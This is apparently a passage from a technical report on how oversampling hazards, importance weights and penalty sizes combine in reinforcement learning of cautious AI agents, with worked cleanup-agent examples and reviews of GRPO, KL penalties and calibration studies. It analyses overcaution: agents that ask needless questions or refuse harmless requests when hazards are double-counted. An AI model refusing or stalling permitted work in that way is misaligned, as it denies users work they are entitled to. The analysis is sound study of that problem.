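Suppose a directory has a 0.2% chance of being live in deployment, or odds of 1 to 499. Enriching live directories by a factor of 100 in training raises the odds to 100 to 499, or about 0.2. The rule multiplies these odds by the penalty of 100 and divides by the enrichment factor of 100, which gives 0.2, so the agent should delete the directory. If the developer forgets to divide by the enrichment factor, the result is 20, and the agent asks instead.

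That oversight is easy to make if one person stratifies the data and another later applies the penalties. When k is set to C, as recommended for stratification, the enrichment already accounts for the whole penalty. Applying C again squares it, which gives the 10,000 in the table.

Margineantu's derivation assumes that each observation is equally common in training and in use. This is generally false when the class frequencies differ, but the error multiplies every class's contribution by the same factor, so it changes no decision. His experiments are less convincing. On an artificial problem with five classes, a decision tree trained on cost-weighted examples did worse than two methods that applied costs to estimated probabilities, and he concluded that stratification is a poor way to handle costs. By his description, however, the tree's weights reflected only the costs, while the other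 two methods also corrected for the changed frequencies, so the tree may have done worse because it lacked that correction.

### When a high product is not double-counting

A product above C changes the agent's behaviour only where the evidence is ambiguous. In the directory example, with both enrichment and the severe penalty, the agent asks when it should delete if the chance of live files is between 0.01% and 0.99%. Below that range it correctly deletes, and above it, it correctly asks. If every live directory contained a file named DO NOT DELETE and no scratch directory did, the extra hazards would only help the agent learn to look for that file.

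Training sets may contain few such easy cases, however, because developers have reason to remove them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection dropped safety tasks from reinforcement learning if its model Beam already handled them reliably after supervised training. This leaves more computing time for tasks the model still gets wrong. But in some of those, harmful and harmless requests look alike, and the training mix has the most influence on these.

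Enriching the benign lookalikes as much as the hazards also avoids double-counting. The relevant k compares live directories with the scratch directories that resemble them, not with everything else in training. Suppose that among directories with no backup and an ambiguous name, one in 500 is live. If the developer adds 100 live directories and 49,900 scratch directories of this kind, the odds that a directory in this group is live stay at 1 to 499, so k is 1.

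Few developers would build 499 harmless cases for every hazard. It is more natural to give each hazard one harmless twin, but this raises the odds of a hazard to 1 to 1, so k is 499. With r = 100, the product is 49,900, and the agent asks whenever the chance of live files is above 0.002%. The twins are still valuable because they show the agent which details distinguish a live directory from a scratch one, but they don't teach it how common each kind is.

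In Beam's case, the odds of a harmful task depend on which other tasks are counted. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one in its safety environment, but that environment made up only 5% of the reinforcement-learning mix for the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour. Harmful tasks were therefore about 4.2% of the whole mix, or odds of 1 to 23. Within the safety environment alone, the odds were 5 to 1, which is 115 times higher. If ordinary coding tasks never look like harmful requests, the relevant odds are 5 to 1. If some do, the right figure is somewhere between the two.

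A developer may also want a product above the usual estimate of C, either as a margin for risk or because they know the stated penalty is too low. This is not double-counting as long as the extra factor has its own reason. A developer who wants five times the normal caution about permanent losses can replace C with 5 × C when calculating w. The product of 10,000 in the directory example is a mistake because both factors of 100 account for the same fact, that losing files is very harmful.

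### What published rewards charge for

In some published training schemes, the agent's caution comes almost entirely from the mix of training cases. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) trained agents to act on benign requests, refuse malicious ones and ask for confirmation on sensitive ones. The right behaviour scored 1 and anything else 0, so r was 1 however much damage the agent could do. They also balanced the frequencies of the three classes to reduce sampling bias. If most real requests are benign, balancing overrepresents the sensitive and malicious ones, and with a flat reward this overrepresentation is what makes the agent careful. The reward for Beam's safety tasks was also pass or fail, and both needless refusals and harmful answers failed.

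Other developers grade harm by severity, but this doesn't necessarily make the penalty severe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. One model scores how well a response follows the safety policy, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none, with minor violations in between. Another scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and a safe refusal can score well on helpfulness if it offers useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores.

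A harmful answer can therefore lose no more than one point. The ratio r is the loss from answering a harmful request divided by the loss from refusing a harmless one. Suppose a good refusal of a harmful request scores 0.7 and a harmful answer scores 0, so answering loses 0.7. If the same kind of refusal scores 0.3 on a harmless request and a full answer scores 1, refusing needlessly also loses 0.7, and r is 1. For r to reach 100, a needless refusal would have to score within 0.007 of a full answer. A developer who didn't check r might believe that the reward already accounted for severity, set w to 1/k, and end up with an agent that treats a catastrophe and a needless refusal as about equally bad.

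The grading does give the model an incentive to choose a mild violation over a severe one, which enrichment can't do on its own because it multiplies both by the same factor. Yuan and colleagues compared a method that uses severity grading with refusal training on two otherwise matched models. In a human evaluation of requests about illicit behaviour, the share of responses rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with the new method. Reviewers found that model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The new method also changed the supervised examples and taught the model to give partial answers, so the improvement can't all be attributed to severity grading. Still, the result suggests that developers can reduce severe mistakes without making a model refuse more.

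*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) grades each agent run on tool use, the inputs given to tools, the final response and helpfulness. It weights these according to the type of task.

| Dimension | Weight in benign tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Tool inputs | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

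The method divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, so the penalty for tool use in harmful tasks is lighter than its weight of 3.0 suggests. Each dimension is scored from −1 to 1, so the final reward also falls in that range. Suppose every weighted dimension is active. An agent that uses a dangerous tool and then gives an unsafe response scores (−3.0 + 0.5 − 2.5)/6.0, or −0.83, which is 1.83 below a perfect run. An agent that needlessly refuses a benign task, and fails only on helpfulness, scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 3.0)/4.5, or −0.33, which is 1.33 below. The first drop is about 1.4 times the second, and doubling every weight for harmful tasks would not change that ratio.

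The tool-use and response dimensions can both penalize the same incident, for example when the agent deletes files and then reports the deletion as a success. Dividing by the weights limits the effect of this apparent double-counting on r. Each dimension also contributes separately to safety. In tests, removing only response safety lowered the safety score by 12.0 percentage points, and removing only tool-use safety lowered it by 5.7 points.

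The training set of Loye and colleagues had 2,000 harmful tasks, 235 sensitive ones and 118 benign ones. Suppose deployment has one harmful task for every 999 benign ones. The table shows what the three mixes would imply if the developers applied no corrective weights.

| Training scheme | Harmful to benign tasks | k | r | k × r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | 1 : 1 | 999 | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
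| *Beam Model Technical Report*, safety tasks only | 5 : 1 | 4,995 | 1 | 4,995 | 0.02% |
| Loye and colleagues | 17 : 1 | 16,900 | 1.4 | about 23,000 | 0.004% |

These figures depend on the assumed deployment rate, and many harmful requests are too obvious for the threshold to matter. The sensitive tasks would also lower the last figure, because the agent is supposed to carry them out. The table doesn't show that any of these models is over-cautious, since a product of 5,000 could be reasonable for a request that might lead to deaths, though it would be excessive for a directory that takes 100 minutes to replace. Loye and colleagues tested a case similar to the directory example. When a user asked the agent to "clear unnecessary files", their model asked for confirmation, while most of the models trained by other methods deleted files without asking. Whether the question was worth asking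 depends on how likely the files were to matter and how hard they would be to replace.

A developer risks double-counting when improving a flat reward. If the developer left a mix of five harmful tasks per harmless one uncorrected and added a penalty of r = 100, the product of w and r would rise from 4,995 to 499,500. The agent would then make worse decisions despite the better reward, unless the developer also reduced w.

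Penalties for particular actions can have a similar effect. *RLVP* (2026) recommends keeping the reward for completing the task and adding penalties for actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. Suppose a cleanup agent earns 1 for deleting scratch data, 0 for asking and −r for deleting live files, and the developer also subtracts c for every delete command. The reward ratio becomes

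(r + c)/(1 − c).

With r = 100 and c = 0.5, the ratio is 201. Although c is small next to the penalty of 100, it roughly doubles the ratio because it halves the reward for deleting scratch data. If c is 1 or more, the agent should never delete anything. *RLVP* pairs each penalty with a credit for meeting the requirement behind it. If the developer penalized only deletions made without first checking for links, an agent that ran the check could still earn the full reward for cleaning up.

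### An audit of k, w and r

A developer can check for double-counting before training by listing k, w and r for each kind of hazard, multiplying them, and comparing the product with a C they are willing to defend. The table shows a hypothetical example for a cleanup agent.

| Kind of hazard | k | w | r | k × w × r | C | Corrected w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live project in a directory that looks like scratch data | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
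| Cache that takes ten minutes to rebuild | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Link from a scratch folder to live files | 20 | 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| User's home directory | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

To calculate k, the developer needs the odds of each hazard against its benign lookalikes, both in training and in deployment. The deployment odds may be a rough estimate, but writing them down lets someone correct them later. w should include anything that changes how much an episode counts, and r has to be the ratio that remains after any rescaling by the training algorithm.

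To find r, the developer has to compare the rewards for acting and stopping in a hazard, then do the same for a benign case, as with the safety scores for GPT-5. The penalty written in the code is not a reliable guide. The comparison also reveals a mistake that no weight can fix. Elkan showed that if one choice is at least as good as another whatever the truth is, a decision-maker never needs the other. If the agent gets as much reward for asking about scratch data as for deleting it, r is infinite, and the best policy is to ask every time.

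C is the hardest column to fill in. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale for agents' actions that could help. It grades an action by whether the environment can undo it, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives another party lasting access. For example, deleting a file from a store that keeps no old versions is irreversible, while creating a draft is not. The scale ranks harms but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another, so a developer can't use its levels as values of C and must still decide how many needless questions each harm is worth. The highest level is for a chain of increasingly severe actions, such as copying data out and then deleting it. If the reward also penalizes each action in the chain, the developer should subtract those penalties from the extra penalty for the chain, or the reward will penalize the same actions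 twice.

In the cleanup agent's audit, the harm to the live project is clearly counted twice. The cache has only a light penalty, but the mix contains so many examples of it that the agent is still ten times too cautious. The links need no correction because k × r already equals C. Restoring their deployment frequency would reduce k × r to 5, and the agent would then delete through a link with a 10% chance of leading to live files.

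The home directory has the same penalty as the live project but a tenth of the enrichment, so its product is 1,000 when it should be 10,000. The developer could give those episodes a weight of 10, but then a few of them could dominate an update. Adding ten times as many home-directory episodes to the mix, or raising r to 1,000, would also bring the product to 10,000. A single weight for the whole hazard set would fix some rows of this table and make others worse. For instance, setting w to 1/k everywhere would correct the live project but reduce the home directory's product to 100.

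## Where the equivalence fails in current reinforcement learning

An audit of k, w and r assumes that the training algorithm uses all three as the developer wrote them. By the episode identity, this assumption holds when training maximises the average return, but developers rarely train language-model agents on the average return alone. Many algorithms also penalise the model for changing too much, rescale its rewards, or limit how far one batch can move it. Some of these steps cancel the effect of showing more hazards, and others cancel the effect of a higher penalty.

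### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often want a trained agent to stay close to the model they started from, called the reference policy or π_ref. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one observation, this is the sum over actions of π(a) × log[π(a)/π_ref(a)], which is zero if the two policies agree. In the form given by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, training then maximises

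average reward − β × KL divergence from π_ref,

where β sets the price of moving away.

At the best policy, no shift of probability from one action to another can help, so R(a) − β × log[π(a)/π_ref(a)] must be the same for every action. Here R(a) is the average reward for action a, given what the agent sees. It follows that

π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β).

Suppose a directory plainly holds live files, and the reference policy would still delete it 90% of the time and ask first 10% of the time. The reward is −1 for deleting and 0 for asking, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. Deleting then has a weight of 0.9 × e⁻¹ = 0.33 and asking a weight of 0.1, so the best policy deletes the files 77% of the time. Showing the agent 100 times as many of these directories doesn't change the best policy, because each extra episode adds a KL penalty as well as a reward. Multiplying the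 reward by 10 reduces deletions to 0.04%.

Enrichment still works when the agent can't tell what the directory holds, because it changes the average reward for deleting. If p is the deployment probability of a hazard given the observation, enriching by k has the same effect as multiplying the harm penalty by k and then dividing every reward for that observation by

1 + p(k − 1).

For the directory without a recent edit, p is 0.04%. With k = 100, the divisor is only 1.04, so enrichment and multiplying the penalty by 100 remain nearly interchangeable. At r = 99, enrichment reduces deletions from 96% to 30%, and the larger penalty reduces them to 27%. The divisor rises to 10.9 at p = 10% and to 100 when the hazard is unmistakable, where it cancels the enrichment completely.

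The KL penalty can also interfere with restoring frequencies. Suppose k = 100, r = 100 and w = 0.01, but the training code applies the weight only to rewards. The reward for deleting plainly live files is then scaled to −1 while the KL penalty stays at full strength, and the agent again deletes them 77% of the time. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which concerns training with several rewards, notes more generally that scaling the reward part of an update doesn't scale the whole objective if the KL coefficient stays fixed. Weighting the whole episode, including its KL penalty, avoids this.

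These numbers come from the formula, not from training runs, and they depend on β being large compared with the rewards. At β = 0.01, even a reward of −1 would make the agent almost certain to ask. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty. They argue that the penalty keeps a model in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, which isn't a concern when rewards come from fixed rules.

### Dividing by the spread within a group

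Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training reasoning models, has the opposite effect, because it can cancel the penalty and leave the frequencies alone. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly the update makes its actions more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

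In eight attempts at a task, an agent faces the same live directory. It deletes the directory twice, for a reward of −1 each time, and asks six times, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives deleting an advantage of −1.73 and asking an advantage of +0.58. If the reward for deleting is −100 instead, the mean is −25 and the standard deviation is 43.3, so the advantages are the same.

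Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give formulas for the advantages in groups with two possible rewards. If m of G attempts earn the higher reward, each has an advantage of √((G − m)/m), and each of the others has −√(m/(G − m)). Neither depends on the size of the rewards, so one harmful attempt among eight gets −2.65 however large its penalty. With two attempts per task, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference in reward, according to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026).

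All the attempts in a group usually face the same directory, and each attempt either deletes it or asks. Deleting loses files if the directory is live and saves a minute if it holds scratch data. When two of eight attempts delete, their advantage is −1.73 in a live directory and +1.73 in a scratch one. Losing the files and saving the minute therefore push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so the result depends only on which kind of directory is more common.

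In these groups, r is effectively 1, whatever value the developer set. Suppose k = 100, and the developer sets r = 99 and applies w = 1/100 to the finished advantages to restore deployment frequencies. Because the effective r is 1, the product is 100 × 1/100 × 1 = 1. The stopping threshold is therefore 50%, the same as with a pass-or-fail grader, even though the reward contains a severe penalty.

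The same cancellation can remove double-counting. The live project in the audit appeared to have a product of 10,000, but under GRPO the product would be 100, which equals C. The uncorrected mix would already give the right threshold, so restoring the frequencies would make the agent reckless.

Some information about severity survives when a group contains more than two outcomes. Suppose one of eight attempts wipes a project and earns −100, another deletes a small cache and earns −1, and the other six ask first and earn 0. Their advantages are −2.65, +0.35 and +0.38. The wipe is still marked as the worst, but deleting the cache scores almost the same as asking. If a group instead has one cache deletion and seven attempts that ask, the deletion gets −2.65, the same advantage the wipe received.

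The 50% threshold follows from the formula. Published experiments confirm the algebra behind it, though not for cleanup agents. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks and added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. When every attempt at a task failed, this bonus was almost the only thing that differed between attempts, and the division magnified it to full size. The magnified advantages showed no trend across bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and in all three runs the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

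Wang's result also matters for judges with bounded scores, which can make r large only by making the penalty for a needless question very small. In a group of rollouts on scratch directories, that small penalty is the only thing that makes the scores differ, and GRPO scales it up until it counts as much as lost files.

### Overconfidence about uncertain outcomes

The division also distorts an agent's stated probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict events that were random given the question. All the predictions in a group shared one outcome, as attempts at the same directory do, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to that outcome. If p is the true chance that the event happens, the average advantage of a prediction under GRPO is approximately

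p × (score if it happens − mean)/σ₁ + (1 − p) × (score if it doesn't − mean)/σ₀.

The means and standard deviations (σ₁ and σ₀) describe the current policy's scores under each outcome. Without division by the standard deviation, the result would be proportional to the true advantage. The division gives an outcome less weight when its scores vary more. As predictions rise above 50%, scores vary more when the event does not happen, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence. The predictions then become more extreme, which weakens the penalty further.

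In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic test with 20 categories of question, GRPO pushed every prediction to either 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available. They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of gene experiments. They compared GRPO with PPO, which learns to estimate the expected reward, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

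| Method | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differed because it depends only on whether a prediction is above 50%, but a cleanup agent needs a threshold nearer 1%. If it reported a 1% chance of live files when the real chance was 30%, a user who relied on the estimate would lose a lot of work. Restoring deployment frequencies would not correct that estimate.

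In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to any number of outcomes. They showed that, for large groups, the division in effect replaces each outcome's probability q with one proportional to q/(σ + ε), where σ is the spread of rewards under that outcome and ε is a small constant. In the cleanup task with r = 99, the spread is 99 times as large in live directories as in scratch ones. A 1% chance of live files therefore counts as about 0.01%, which cancels the penalty. Ye and colleagues also trained an agent to search for evidence and forecast real events. They found that the division made its probabilities worse but hardly affected how often its top choice was right.

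### Keeping severity in the update

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They were concerned with mathematics problems, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. For agents, removing the division also preserves the size of the penalty. If an agent deletes a live directory in two of eight attempts, each deletion has an advantage of −0.75 at r = 1 and −75 at r = 100.

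Bay and Yearick's identity gives the size of each group's update. In the table, the eight attempts are all at a live directory.

| Attempts that delete, out of eight | GRPO, any r | Dr. GRPO, r = 1 | Dr. GRPO, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Showing an agent more hazards and raising the penalty have different effects even when advantages aren't divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an agent asks before deleting a live directory only 1% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has about an 8% chance of containing even one question. When all eight attempts delete the directory, they get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing even from a penalty of a million. Showing it 100 live directories produces about eight groups it can learn from. Both methods may lead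 to the same best policy, but early in training only the extra hazards help the agent find it.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. In standard GRPO, a harmful command in a 2,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty per token that it would get in a 200-token response. Long episodes would therefore have a lower effective r, even though the same files are lost.

Several later projects also leave out the division by the standard deviation, as do Ye and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trained models to express their uncertainty honestly, found that leaving it out raised its main score by 0.06 on average.

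A developer who keeps the division has to apply the importance weight afterwards. Multiplying the rewards by w = 0.01 first turns −100 into −1, but GRPO still produces an advantage of −1.73. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to inspect large photographs, gives each group its own weight. Dividing each group by its own scale would cancel that weight, so *ViRA* divides the whole batch by one number. *CARE What Fails* (2025) keeps a separate scale for each group but reduces the influence of wrong answers after dividing. Likewise, after the division, a developer could multiply the advantages of hazard groups by C/k, the weight that suits a pass-or-fail reward.

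Another solution is to normalise task rewards and harm penalties separately. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that if a developer adds them up first, a penalty with weight λ has an effective weight of

λ × (spread of the penalty) / (spread of the total).

If the weights are applied before standardising, raising one penalty changes the influence of every other component. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise each component first and then apply the weights. In the cleanup task, harm varies only in live directories and task reward only in scratch ones, so the ratio of the two weights becomes r. Girgis and colleagues point out that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective, but in their tests it kept agents closer to the stated limits.

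Some reinforcement learning methods raise the weight on a penalty until violations fall to a target rate, but the violation rate they measure depends on the training mix. Suppose one directory in 1,000 is live in deployment and k = 100, so hazards make up 9.1% of training episodes. If the developer allows harm in 1% of episodes, the agent can meet that target in training while deleting 11% of live directories. In deployment, this causes harm in only 0.011% of episodes, about 90 times less often than the developer specified.

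### Batch-wide scaling and clipping

Dividing a batch's advantages by one number preserves the ratios between advantages within that batch, but not necessarily across batches. Suppose a batch has 64 tasks with eight attempts each, and the agent deletes in a quarter of them. If all the directories are scratch data, the spread of the advantages is 0.43. One live directory with r = 100 raises the spread to 5.4, so the division shrinks every advantage in that batch about 12 times as much. Only 6% of batches contain a live directory, and in the rest the scratch directories keep their full influence. Over many batches, the effective r is about 8 and the threshold is about 11%.

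*REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends batch-wide scaling and argues that the method's bias disappears as batches grow, giving 1,024 as an example size. With eight attempts per task, a batch of that size has 128 tasks, far too few to contain a one-in-1,000 hazard every time. Enrichment solves the problem if the developer weights the advantages before the batch-wide division. With k = 100 and w = 1/100, about six of the 64 directories are live, and each contributes roughly the same spread as a scratch directory. The divisor then hardly changes from batch to batch, and r keeps its full value of 100.

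Reward clipping discards differences in severity more simply. If the training code limits rewards to between −1 and 1, a penalty of −100 becomes −1 before the algorithm uses it. As a result, r is 1 with or without a division, while the extra hazards keep their full effect.

PPO and GRPO use a different kind of clipping to limit how far an action's probability can move while the algorithm reuses one batch of attempts. With a typical limit of 20%, a harmful attempt stops contributing to the update once the probability of its actions falls below 0.8 times the old value, though a single large step can overshoot this limit. A penalty of −100 may reach the limit sooner than a penalty of −1, but it can't lower the probability much further with the same batch. Reducing the probability of a deletion from 90% to 1% would take about 20 batches that contain a live directory, however severe the penalty.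 At the natural rate, where 6% of batches contain one, this would take more than 300 batches in total.

This kind of clipping seems to change the speed of learning more than its result. Bereket and Leskovec tried limits of 20% and 0.1%, and the methods that didn't divide by the standard deviation remained well calibrated under both.

### Asking when the user might be wrong

With more than two actions, raising a hazard's frequency and raising its penalty can produce different policies, even under an algorithm that maximises the plain average return. The example with the option to archive a directory showed that enrichment can make an agent ask needless questions. A higher penalty can make an agent refuse when it should ask.

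Suppose asking takes one minute, and when the directory is live, the user approves the deletion by mistake 1% of the time. Refusing takes the user three minutes, because they have to sort out the files themselves. The table gives the expected loss in minutes.

| Action | Live directory | Live, 100 times the penalty | Live, 100 times the hazards | Scratch directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 99 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 0 |
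| Ask | 2 | 100 | 199 | 1 |
| Refuse | 3 | 3 | 300 | 3 |

Showing the agent more hazards multiplies every payoff in the live-directory column by the same factor, so asking remains better than refusing. Raising the penalty for a lost directory gives the user's rare mistakes more weight, and the agent should then refuse whenever the chance of live files is above 2%. If losing a directory really is that bad, refusing is right, and an agent trained on extra hazards would ask when it should refuse. If the larger penalty was meant only as a safety margin, the refusals are a side effect.

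An agent can learn this difference only if training sometimes penalizes it for acting on a mistaken approval. Sha and colleagues trained their agent with a simulated user that answers confirmation requests with a random yes or no, and the agent is rewarded for asking and then following the answer. In this training, asking is therefore always right for a sensitive request, even though a real user might approve something harmful.

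Sha and colleagues' benign, sensitive and malicious requests also show why class frequencies can't always replace costs. For any two classes, Elkan's formula sets the relative weight of their examples to the ratio between the costs of the two possible mistakes. Zhou and Liu's test for consistent costs asks whether one set of class weights satisfies all the pairs. Here is a plausible set of costs that fails:

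| Pair of classes | Cost of the dangerous mistake | Cost of the cautious mistake | Relative weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and benign | 20, for acting without checking | 1, for a needless check | 20 |
| Malicious and benign | 100, for acting | 5, for refusing | 20 |
| Malicious and sensitive | 100, for checking with the attacker, who says yes | 5, for refusing | 20 |

The first two rows require malicious and sensitive requests to have the same weight, but the last row requires malicious requests to have 20 times the weight of sensitive ones. No training mix can do both, so a developer who wants these penalties has to put them in the reward.

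### Hazards that arise during an episode

The episode identity also requires the hazard to be settled before the agent acts. Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *FIRE*, studied a case where it isn't. Their system decides which server near a mobile user should run the user's software and whether to keep a backup on another. Servers can fail partway through an episode, with a probability of about 1% per step in their example. A failure does much harm only if there is no usable backup.

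Siew and colleagues developed a method that simulates failures more often than they occur and learns the long-run cost of each decision. They weight each step as Frank and colleagues did, and they proved that the basic version of the method converges to the best policy for the true failure rate.

A single weight for all hazard episodes can't make the same correction. Suppose a 20-step job has a failure rate of 0.1% per step in deployment and 10% in training. Each failure multiplies the ratio of an episode's training probability to its deployment probability by 111. Relative to an episode with no failures, an episode with one failure therefore needs a weight of 1/111, and an episode with two needs 1/12,321. At least two failures occur in 61% of training episodes, against 0.02% in deployment. Giving every hazard episode a weight of 1/111 would leave the agent preparing for repeated failures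 that almost never happen in deployment.

Changing the failure rate also changes what happens afterwards, and a higher penalty does not reproduce that effect. Suppose a failure ends the job and deducts 1 point. The agent can choose a 20-step job worth 20 points or a 5-step job worth 8 points.

| Training | 20-step job | Five-step job |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate of 0.1% per step | 19.6 | 8.0 |
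| 111 times the penalty for a failure | 17.4 | 7.4 |
| Failure rate of 10% per step | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With the higher penalty, the long job is still the better choice. At the higher failure rate, only 12% of long jobs finish, so the agent learns to take the short job. The agent has become worse at planning, and no single cost ratio describes the change.

Siew and colleagues assume that failures occur regardless of what the agent does. An agent that redefines `$HOME` and then deletes the wrong directory breaks this assumption. To oversample that hazard, a developer could start 10% of episodes just after the redefinition. The agent would get plenty of practice checking before it deletes, but in those episodes it would not choose whether to redefine `$HOME`. Training would also discourage the redefinition less once the agent handled the aftermath well.

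The right weight would also change during training. If the agent redefines `$HOME` in one job in 100 at first, k is 11 for the mix with 10% of these episodes. If training cuts that rate to one job in 1,000, k rises to 111, and a weight fixed at 1/11 makes these episodes count ten times as much as they should. A penalty for the deletion itself has neither problem. It applies wherever the deletion happens, and in complete episodes it also discourages the earlier steps that led to the deletion.

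### Importance weights that fade

Even if the algorithm applies the weights correctly, they may have little lasting effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images for 1,000 passes. They used 17 settings, with the weight of a dog relative to a cat ranging from 1/256 to 256. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but by the end the effect had vanished for most settings. Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting points.

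A large network can eventually classify every training image correctly, and from then on it no longer has to trade one mistake against another. For an example the network already gets right, the loss is roughly e^(−m), where m is how far the network's log-odds favour the correct answer. Multiplying that loss by 256 is the same as reducing m by 5.5, which matters when m is 3 but not when it has grown to 100.

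Byrd and Lipton took the idea from a theoretical result about linear models. If a straight boundary can separate two classes, long training moves it to the position with the widest gap on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. The effect of copying an example should therefore fade with training, as the effect of weighting it does, while a new example can still move the boundary. This is another reason to give an agent varied hazards instead of repeating a few.

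The importance weights' effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton used a different network design or the Adam optimiser, and when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, each preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton found the L2 result awkward because it makes the effect of an importance weight depend on an unrelated setting.

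*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained formally why the effect of the weights fades, based on the kind of solution gradient descent tends to find. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that in training of limited length, weights can still affect performance on new data through the gap between the classes and the balance between training and deployment data. Neither paper suggests that a weight of 1/100 will reliably make an example count one hundredth as much.

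Byrd and Lipton listed reinforcement learning among the fields their finding might affect, but they tested only classifiers with fixed datasets. An agent that learns online makes new attempts throughout training. More importantly, the weights matter most when live and scratch directories look the same. No amount of training can teach a network to tell those directories apart, so it still has to accept more of one mistake to make fewer of the other.

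The danger is again that the agent memorises particular directories. Once it handled each one correctly, all its attempts at that directory would earn the same reward, so the advantages would be zero and neither k nor w would have any further effect. The agent's behaviour in a new, ambiguous directory would depend on what it had learned before that point.

The gene experiments of Bereket and Leskovec are somewhat reassuring, although they didn't use importance weights. Their language model was trained by reinforcement learning for 16 passes through its examples. Without GRPO's division, its probabilities for unseen genes were still off by only about four percentage points on average. If it had memorised individual outcomes, it would probably have become overconfident. An agent trained for a similar length of time could plausibly keep the effect of its weights, but a direct test would have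 to vary w while keeping the hazards the same.

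## What training runs show about hazard-heavy mixes

If an uncorrected mix acts like a heavier penalty on harm, models that train on more hazards should refuse more, including when they should help. Several groups have trained language models on mixes with many harmful requests and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones. Most of these models answer questions and don't operate tools, so the hazard is a harmful request and stopping means refusing it. None of the groups tried to restore deployment frequencies, so their results show what happens when developers enrich a mix without correcting for it.

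### Harmful shares from 10% to 90%

In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five times with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds of a harmful prompt from 1:9 to 9:1, which multiplies k by 81. The reward was the same in every run. An answer to a harmful prompt earned up to one point for being harmless, and an answer to a harmless prompt earned up to one point for being helpful.

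Each model was then tested on four kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, and on XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Models trained on more harmful prompts resisted more attacks, refused more safe questions and reasoned more briefly. With only harmful prompts in the mix, and nothing to penalise needless refusals, the reward soon levelled off, the answers became very short, and the model refused harmless requests as well.

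The theory predicts a change in this direction, but a greater effective weight on harm may not be the only cause. Both runs used 2,000 prompts, so the 90% run included only 200 harmless ones, against 1,800 in the 10% run, and its model had less chance to learn what a harmless request looks like. The experiment also can't show whether a larger penalty would have had the same effect, and GRPO's usual division by each group's standard deviation would have hidden most of the increase.

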